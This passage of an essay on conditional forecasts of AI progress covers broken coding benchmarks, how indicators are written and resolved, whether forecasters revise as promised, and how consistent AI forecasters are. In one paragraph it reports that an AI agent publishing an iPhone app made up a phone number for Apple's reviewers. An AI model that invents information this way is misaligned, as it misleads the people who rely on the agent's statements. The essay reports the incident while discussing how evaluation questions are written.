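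OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some faults made tasks too hard, while others let incomplete solutions pass, so the score could be too low or too high.

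The problem may not be general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks on which leading companies had published results and from those on which they had not. The differences were not much larger than those between random groups of benchmarks, so the study found no statistically significant sign that companies were optimizing for tests or reporting scores selectively. But it counted a benchmark as a target only if a company had published a result on it. Companies may also train for tests they never report, which would make the two groups look more alike.

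*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives another reason to be suspicious of benchmark scores. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time. Practice on similar problems is harder to detect than this exact recall, and it can also raise a score by more than it raises general ability.

A better condition would require an independent evaluator to test the model on private tasks written after its training ended. Before setting a threshold, the question writer should also check how many of the tasks are solvable. Another option is to require success on two tests of the same skill from different sources, since training for one is less likely to help with the other.

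### Conditions that come true in unexpected ways

A real achievement can also satisfy a condition in a way the forecaster didn't imagine. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can fail. In the invented tree, the first indicator was AI companies reaching $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2028. An AI company could help reach that total by merging with a large retailer and counting the retailer's sales.

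Suppose that in 5% of all futures only a merger would satisfy the condition, and that the milestone has a 16% chance in these futures, as in the rest of the "no" branch. Counting them as "yes" raises the indicator's probability from 50% to 55% and lowers the milestone forecast given the indicator from 48% to 45%. That is a small change before the question resolves. But if it resolves yes because of a merger, a reader who looks only at the resolution will give the milestone a 45% chance when it should be 16%. The question's writer could avoid this by counting only revenue from selling AI models and services.

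An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows how much can depend on a few words. They asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, only $25 of which went on development. But a person had to step in once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

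"Will an AI publish an app?" would resolve yes on this result and "Will an AI publish an app without human help?" would resolve no, but neither answer describes well what the agent could do. A more useful question would state how many times people may intervene and why, how many attempts the agent gets, and whether deception disqualifies it. Metaculus' *Question writing* advises making the title match the resolution conditions. This matters especially in a conditional pair because many forecasters will picture the indicator from its title.

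### What a "no" can mean

An indicator can fail to occur for reasons with opposite implications for timelines. AI may have progressed slowly, a war may have stopped chip production, or regulators may have intervened. Or companies may have stopped running the test because it had become too easy for their models.

Suppose half of all futures end in "no" on a benchmark question. In this invented example, the "no" futures break down as follows:

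| Reason | Share of "no" futures | Chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 10% |
| War or regulation | 20% | 15% |
| Nobody runs the test any more | 20% | 55% |

The forecast for the whole branch is 20%. Anyone who applies it after companies have dropped the test will be 35 points too low.

Developers do drop and change tests. The AI 2025 survey, which collected forecasts of AI progress during that year, asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its systems "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI then changed how it tracked those risks, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reported that the organizers could no longer resolve the question. OpenAI also stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. A question on whether OpenAI would publish a score of 90% by the end of the year would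 then probably have resolved "no", however good its models became.

The question's writer can guard against this by having it resolve "no" only if someone has tested a leading model within, say, the last six months and the model fell short. If nobody has run such a test, the question is annulled. The writer can also name a replacement test in advance, though OpenAI's experience with SWE-Bench Pro shows that the replacement may not last long either. War and regulation call for another branch, so that forecasters give separate estimates for "no" with and without a major war or new restrictions, but each extra branch leaves fewer forecasts to score.

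### Which indicators people choose, and who answers

Selection begins before anyone makes a forecast, because question writers favor skills that a computer can grade, such as coding. These are also the skills developers can most easily train, so most indicators on a list could occur while AI remained poor at messier work. The list would then make progress look broader than it was. Kapoor and colleagues suggest judging long, realistic tasks by closely inspecting what the agent did, but they acknowledge that such tests are hard to repeat and need expert judges. A list could include a few such tasks alongside the benchmarks, with judges chosen in advance.

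People also pay more attention to indicators that occur than to those that don't. If ten independent indicators each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A commentator who discusses only the one that occurred, and raises the forecast because of it, breaks the averaging rule, since the other nine should each have lowered the forecast slightly. Early resolution makes this worse because a "yes" can arrive years before a "no". A fixed list of indicators, with a deadline for each and a report on every one, would prevent both errors.

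A conditional probability can also depend on which forecasters answer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that every question in the AI 2025 survey was optional, so different people may have answered different questions. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, so people who answered before the announcement knew less about AI progress than those who answered after it. If a similar survey asked about an indicator's two branches in separate optional questions, the difference between the answers could come from who responded and when.

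Such differences do not always show up on benchmark questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the survey's benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about future scores but disagree about what those scores would mean, and cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Lifland, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. A survey of benchmark forecasts alone would miss much of that disagreement.

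An organizer should ask each person, in one sitting, for the indicator's probability, the milestone's unconditional probability, and the milestone's probability both if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. Publishing the average change within each person's forecasts would keep differences between respondents from looking like an effect of the condition. That average would still describe only the people who chose to take part, so the organizer should also report their unconditional timelines alongside those of a broader group.

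## Whether forecasters revise as they said they would

A conditional forecast is partly testable before the milestone resolves. Once the indicator occurs, the forecaster gives a new probability for the milestone, which can be compared with the one stated in advance. A match does not show that either probability is accurate, since a forecaster can move to 40% as promised and still be badly wrong. But this comparison is possible years before the forecast can be scored, and it shows how well people's stated updates predict what they later believe.

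### Learning X and learning only X

A stated P(Y|X) averages over everything else the forecaster might know by the time X occurs. When X occurs, the forecaster also knows other facts, E, and should report P(Y|X, E). Suppose someone gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance if an AI wins olympiad gold. They think there is an even chance that AI will also be doing a lot of ordinary office work by then. If it is, their forecast will be 60%, and if not, 20%. Either forecast would be consistent with the stated 40%, despite differing from it by 20 points.

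The two figures average to 40%, and the same rule holds for any consistent forecaster:

Average of P(Y|X, E) over every E that might accompany X = P(Y|X)

One gap therefore proves little, but the gaps across many indicators should average zero. If revised forecasts typically land 20 points above or below the stated ones, the number of independent cases needed to detect an average bias of 10 points is about

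n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 20/10]² ≈ 31

This allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real bias. The true requirement would be higher because AI indicators tend to move together.

The right test is to compare a forecaster's stated conditional forecast with their forecast after the indicator occurs, however gradually they got there. The size of the jump on the day is a poor test, because evidence about an indicator usually arrives before the indicator does. Epoch AI points out that in May 2025, two months before the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who kept Christiano's forecasts of 40% with a gold medal and 23.7% without would already have been at 37% once gold looked 82% likely, the price on one Manifold market. The medal would then have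 added only three points.

The same problem arises when an indicator doesn't occur. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. No model reached that, which by itself pointed to longer timelines. But the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. A forecast conditional only on "no eight-hour model by August" would have averaged this case with ones where progress had stalled.

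Revisions also have to be checked person by person. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that the group as a whole can have little reason to update on a result even when some of its members have good reason to.

### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

The most direct test found so far concerns biological risk, not AI timelines. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe two FRI surveys, one before and one after forecasters learned the results of a randomized trial. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial to test whether language models help novices do laboratory biology.

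*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

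For the first survey, FRI recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their median forecasts were that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. They also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. To see how trial results would affect that estimate, FRI asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the 2025 results.

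| Assumption or survey | Median risk of a major outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| First survey | 0.3% |
| 5% succeed in a 2026 repeat | 0.3% |
| 25% of the AI group succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 5% of the internet group | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed in a 2026 repeat | 1.3% |
| Second survey, after the 2025 results | 0.2% |

The direction of the revisions fits the stated forecasts. Participants had said that more success in the laboratory would mean more risk, and the novices did worse than participants had expected. Afterward, 26 participants lowered their risk forecasts, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 26 to nine would occur about 0.6% of the time.

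The size of the revisions is harder to judge because the conditional forecasts were about a different trial. After a poor result with 2025 models, newer models might still do much better, so that result should lower the risk forecast less than the same result in 2026 would. Yet the revised median was 0.2%, below the 0.3% that forecasters gave conditional on a 5% success rate in 2026. The use of medians may explain this mismatch. The original median is also uncertain by as much as the whole revision. A footnote implies that it was 0.2% for all 77 people and 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice, while the main text gives 0.3% for both.

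Of the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, six (40%) lowered their risk forecasts, the same share as in the whole group. The median for these 15 fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Even an accurate forecaster may have allowed for some chance of a large effect, which the results then made less likely. But if surprise at the trial were the main cause of the revisions, these 15 should have revised less than the others, because they had less to learn from the results.

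Some of the change could be due to the respondents seeing each other's forecasts as well as the trial results. Their answers moved closer together, but FRI had no comparison group that saw the other forecasts without the results, so the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

How much someone learned from the trial also depends on how closely they read it. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% for growing cells, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters' median predictions had implied that AI would multiply success at completing all three core tasks by about 2.25. The trial showed that the forecasters had greatly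 overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it was much less decisive about how much AI helps in relative terms.

One pattern in the revisions is consistent with the stated forecasts. Participants thought the trial was strongly related to whether novices could make an influenza virus and more weakly related to the risk of an outbreak. After the results came out, they cut their forecasts of the novices' ability by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

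An earlier conditional forecast may not have fared as well. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Hong and colleagues write that leading models already outperform experts on troubleshooting benchmarks, but the median in Parry and colleagues' first survey was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different panels and models may not yet have gained some of the other abilities.

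### The AI Futures Project's changing link

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has published an unusually detailed record of its timeline forecasts, including several updates in 2026 that explained what had changed. Until that autumn, its main milestone was an automated coder, defined as AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for coding, if it had to choose.

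| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributed the change partly to METR's time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

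A simple calculation separates the two changes. It starts from METR's figure of 1.5 hours that April, counts 2,000 working hours in a year, and gives the months until the time horizon reaches each requirement:

| Time horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 66 | 48 |
| One year | 57 | 42 |

Together, the changes bring the automated coder forward by 24 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change comes first. The group's own model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, partly because it allows the doublings to speed up.

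A shorter doubling time makes the indicator arrive sooner, while a lower requirement changes what its arrival implies. If someone had asked Kokotajlo in January how likely an automated coder was once the time horizon reached one year, his answer should have been well below 50%. By April it would have been about 50%, although no model had come close to a one-year time horizon. He attributed the change to how impressive he found Anthropic's model Opus 4.6. That may have been a good reason, but nobody could have predicted the change from a conditional forecast about time horizons.

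In April the group's members called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, but by August they preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the level needed at 20, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the group had written a conditional pair about time horizons in April, it would have used an indicator that its members trusted less four months later.

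One revision did go as the AI Futures Project had said it would. Before the 2026 data came in, a reader asked how the group's uncertainty would change over the year. The group replied that its forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if timelines shortened or stayed about the same, but might become less confident if they lengthened. In August, timelines had shortened slightly and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident. However, they attributed this to better models and evidence, and the prediction was too vague to be strong evidence that they revise as they say they will.

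### A surprise in November

METR's report on Anthropic led to much larger revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

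The August model simulates many possible futures, so it provides something close to a forecast stated in advance. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and selected the futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later because those futures had slower growth. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the speedup developed as well as its size in November.

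The authors also used simpler methods, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, rather than simply adopting the model's answer. They looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. This was a sensible response to an event that had such a low probability under the model. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a model is sound, and an event has a 4% chance if it is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Once the event happens, their confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 55%, and they should rely less on its predictions of what would follow.

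Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people took the evidence too far. METR's report covers the automation of AI research, but not whether automated research would quickly lead to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines often doubt that it would, because reaching this broader milestone may require data from outside AI research. Suppose a forecaster gave superhuman AI research before 2028 a 20% chance. If that happened, they gave the broader milestone a 50% chance by the same date, and otherwise no chance, for 10% overall. If the report raises the first probability to 60%, the overall probability of the broader milestone should rise to 30%. A forecaster who raises it to 50% has also raised the conditional probability from 50% to 83%, and needs a separate reason for doing so. Lifland and colleagues give the broader milestone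 a 35–65% chance before 2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions were in the right direction but that many people were making up for earlier failures to update. On this view, a revision made in November reflects both METR's report and evidence that the forecaster had ignored for months. Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted.

People still disagreed after the report. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil gave it about 20%. Unless both had written down conditional forecasts beforehand, nobody can tell whether they interpreted the evidence differently or started from different probabilities.

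A forecaster can try to work out afterward why a forecast was wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews a forecast that gave AI a 7% chance of solving a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. Todd had not expected scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, to rise so quickly, which was a mistake about the indicator. Todd had also thought there might be a larger gap between answering such questions and having new insights, which was a mistake about the link between the indicator and the outcome. A conditional forecast made beforehand would have shown how much each mistake contributed, whereas Todd's account relies on hindsight.

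### Christiano after the gold medal

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. He does not seem to have published new figures for either forecast after the 2025 olympiad. After the related Manifold market resolved, one reader commented that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

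His views are much clearer by November 2026, when he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. On the same assumption, his forecast of transformative AI by 2040 must be at least that high, and is presumably well above the 40% he had given if an AI won a gold medal. This does not show that he revised by too much, because he had 16 more months of evidence and the 40% was an average over all the futures in which an AI won gold, including many with slower progress afterward.

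### The indicators in FRI's tree

FRI's conditional tree could provide a better test, because its forecasters said how each indicator would change their estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues proposed checking whether forecasters revise as they said they would, starting in 2030, as the questions begin to resolve. Some indicators could occur well before then, such as AI systems buying goods on their own or a costly incident of AI deception. An indicator counts only if it meets the thresholds in the written criteria, so a news story about an AI that shops online is not enough. If an indicator occurs in 2026 and forecasters do not answer again until 2030, their new estimates will also reflect four years of other evidence.

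The purchasing indicator would test whether forecasters keep their forecasts about the same when they said they would. The superforecasters had expected to learn almost nothing from it, so a large revision would contradict that expectation.

A different problem with the deep learning revenue question is that its answer can be nearly certain long before it officially resolves. It resolves yes only if revenue keeps doubling every two years until 2030. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The question covers more than these two companies, and growth could still slow. But if growth continues, forecasters will probably do most of their revising before the question resolves.

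How much a forecaster should revise after AI restricts voting, movement or money will depend on the details of the event. The indicator occurs if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months. A government that used AI to run an internet shutdown it would have ordered anyway might meet the second condition. The superforecaster who had expected to raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% probably had something much worse in mind, and could reasonably stay close to 0.1% after such a shutdown.

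## Conditional forecasts made by AI systems

FRI's forecasters may not return to their questions until 2030, but an AI system can repeat a conditional forecast on the day an indicator occurs. An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that has it search for evidence, split up the question and settle on a probability. In 2026 the best of these systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy by July, although FRI had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question,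 compared with 20 points a year earlier. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first.

### What AI makes cheaper

A company that sells AI forecasts charges the same fee whether or not the condition comes true, so there are no bets to refund, and the user doesn't need to attract a crowd. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a forecast by FutureSearch's system that took five minutes and cost $8 in credits. At that price, forecasting the milestone in all 1,024 scenarios of a tree with ten yes-or-no indicators would cost about $8,200. A person who spent 20 minutes on each scenario, as FRI's forecasters did on each question, would need 341 hours.

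AI can also write the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them the following January, with about 95% accuracy. They estimate about 4% of the questions needed to be annulled, half of Metaculus' historical rate. The agents resolved 436 questions as yes. If each question had been the indicator in one conditional pair, researchers could have scored that many "if yes" forecasts once their milestones resolved, far more than any platform has collected.

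That would help measure skill on questions that resolve within months, but it would not make a distant milestone resolve sooner. A thousand runs of one system also should not be counted as a thousand independent forecasts, because they can all share the same mistake.

### Conditions and decisions at FutureSearch

FutureSearch and at least two competitors, Preseen and Mantic, offer conditional forecasts as a product. A FutureSearch user enters the outcome and the condition separately, and the system forecasts the outcome once with the condition true and once with it false. It works on both branches together to keep them compatible. For a yes-or-no outcome, it returns two probabilities and one explanation covering both. For a date, it returns a range for each branch, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The user can apply one condition to a whole list of questions or give each question its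 own.

This output leaves out the probability of the condition and the unconditional forecast, so anyone who wants to check the averaging rule has to request them separately. FutureSearch advises treating two nearly identical branches as a finding that the condition doesn't matter, but they could also mean that the system failed to take the condition into account.

FutureSearch offers a different function, called "decision", for conditions that the user controls, such as how much to fund a project. It forecasts the effect of choosing each option. In the invented example of compute restrictions, a perfect conditional forecast would be 50% with restrictions and 40% without, while a perfect decision forecast would be 35% and 45%. A legislator who used the conditional forecast would think that restrictions raise the probability when they lower it.

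Researchers at FRI suggested to Alexander that an AI could estimate an effect by controlling for other influences, making a separate forecast for every combination of them. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. Dynomight's objection that every important influence has to be included still applies.

### FRI's unpublished test

According to Alexander, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Alexander writes that the systems seemed to misunderstand the concept. FRI does not seem to have published the test, so the size of the gap and the nature of the misunderstanding are not public. With Christiano's figures, for example, the answer should be 40%, but a confused system might report 3.2%, the chance of both a gold medal and transformative AI, or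 25%, the forecast that ignores the medal.

The researchers expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasting, with no sudden jump once models learn the concept. In November 2026 they thought AI was still worse at it than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They were preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months. FRI had published no results from it by early December.

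The record on ordinary questions may also not carry over because conditional questions about AI seldom have a busy market to copy from. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, and the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price by a statistically convincing margin.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

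Researchers can test some aspects of a conditional forecast without waiting for any outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models related questions separately and checked whether the answers followed ten rules of probability. One was the multiplication rule, P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(X and Y). They counted a violation when the mismatch was at least as serious as giving the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. Answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, violated the multiplication rule in 41% of the cases built from forecasting platforms' questions and 66% of those built from news articles. They violated the averaging rule in nearly half the cases in both sets.

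Models that violated the multiplication rule more tended to be less accurate on ordinary questions. The correlation between these violations and the Brier score was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions, higher than for most of the other rules. For the averaging rule, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the relationship to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy a rule did not reliably improve its accuracy.

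A forecaster can pass such tests without knowing anything about the future. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the averaging rule but not the multiplication rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Treating all events as unrelated satisfies both rules. Using Christiano's figures, a forecaster who did this would give transformative AI a 25% chance with or without the medal, and give the medal and transformative AI a 2% chance of both happening. Forecasts of 10% with the medal, 26.3% without it and 0.8% for both events are also consistent, even though they imply that a gold medal makes transformative AI less likely.

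Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the sure loss from de Finetti's argument to measure the consistency of 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. The profit that a bettor could guarantee ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked against the most consistent model to 20% against the least. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the models' accuracy differed much less than their consistency. Adding questions about two stocks together made the forecasts less consistent. This is a bad sign for conditional forecasts, which depend on how likely two events are to happen together.

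A better method of removing contradictions can also improve accuracy. In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). The model lowered the Brier penalty by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. An untrained language model given the same job removed all the inconsistency but raised the penalty by 4%. Yuan and colleagues tested opposites, complete sets of outcomes, and events that imply one another, but not conditional probabilities.

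### Replaying history in Freeciv

To measure accuracy on all three kinds of forecast, FRI uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade, do research and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) let computer players run a game to turn 60 and then gave forecasters a written report on the state of the world. The questions concern the next 210 turns. Suppose X is a civilization becoming a republic and Y is its treasury passing some threshold later on. The game can settle each kind of forecast:

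- P(Y), the ordinary forecast: continue the game and see whether Y happens.
- P(Y|X), the conditional forecast: run many games and find how often Y happens in those where the civilization becomes a republic on its own.
- P(Y|do(X)), the causal forecast: load the saved game, change the government to a republic, and continue from there.

The last two can differ because civilizations that become republics on their own may already be richer.

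When Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, they had not released any P(Y|X) questions, the kind that matters most for signposts. They had piloted causal questions with two changes to the game, a switch to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. For all nine models examined, forecasts made with knowledge of the change were closer on average to what happened in the edited game than the original forecasts were.

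A control experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, so adding a condition did not in itself make the forecasts worse. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. The model did respond to the content of the condition, but its forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. This is compatible with the earlier result if the original forecasts would have done even worse in the edited game.

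Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test on the same game with eleven newer models. They made eleven kinds of change, each paired with a placebo edit that should have almost no effect, and scored how well the models predicted the size of the effects:

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

Predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the score is −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and the worst scored −0.65. Most predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but they overreacted, moving their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for the real changes. Skill at ordinary forecasts did not prevent these errors. For example, GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting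 quantities in unedited games but one of the weaker models at predicting the direction of an effect.

Overreaction would distort a list of signposts. If an AI doubled Christiano's 15-point update on a gold medal but still followed the averaging rule, the medal's value of information would almost quadruple.

### From the game to AI timelines

These results apply to AI timelines only if the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasting skill is similar in Freeciv and in the real world. Alexander sees no obvious reason why it should differ. The available evidence concerns ordinary forecasts. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between accuracy in Freeciv and accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. Nobody can make the same comparison for conditional questions yet, because there are no real-world scores for them.

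Forecasters must also be able to learn how an indicator relates to a milestone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on predicting the size of effects in CivWorldBench, but +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it software tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Forecasters of AI development have no such manual and no other histories of AI development to learn from.

Models' forecasts also depend on past patterns continuing. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study using FRI's version of the game, finds that models do well by extrapolating regularities and fail when they are too confident that those regularities will survive a war or a conquest. In the longest-range forecasts, models gave each treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half did. For AI timelines, the corresponding shock could be a sudden acceleration, which forecasters have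 already had trouble with.

### Would a condition remove the bias?

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, not long before OpenAI published its solution to one, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a feat of that kind was about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP's panelists, predicted in August 2025 that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year.

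Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about progress. Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious: doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Whether conditioning on an indicator would correct such a bias depends on where the mistake lies. Suppose an accurate forecaster gives fast AI progress a 70% chance and a cautious one gives it 30%. Both agree that the indicator has an 80% chance of occurring if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow, and that the milestone has a 60% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Given the speed of progress, the indicator and the milestone are independent.

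| Forecast of the milestone | Cautious | Accurate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 25% | 45% | 20 |
| If the indicator occurs | 41.6% | 55.2% | 13.6 |
| If it does not | 14.8% | 28.4% | 13.6 |
| If two such indicators occur | 53.6% | 58.7% | 5.1 |

Here the condition removes about a third of the error, and a second indicator removes most of the rest. Cheap AI forecasts of many branches would help against this kind of mistake.

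Now suppose the cautious forecaster is right about the pace but thinks the milestone happens in only 30% of fast futures. The unconditional forecast is 21 points too low. If the indicator occurs, the error grows to 27 points because fast futures are then more likely, and further indicators of fast progress would increase it again.

The Millennium Prize forecast probably included a mistake of the second kind. By the summer of 2026, forecasters knew that AI had won olympiad gold and had reached 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, yet they gave a famous open problem only a 5% chance. The AI forecasters' estimates were also too low, so replacing people with AI would not obviously help.

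Researchers could use Freeciv to study the first kind of mistake. Each world in CivWorldBench has hidden settings for how fast research goes, how fast cities grow and how often disasters strike. Li and colleagues asked models to infer these settings from reports on the game. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 0.93 is the estimated ceiling, the best model scored 0.17, while GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools scored 0.52. A researcher could tell an AI forecaster that research is probably slow, run games in which it is fast, and measure how much of the error this causes remains after each indicator occurs.
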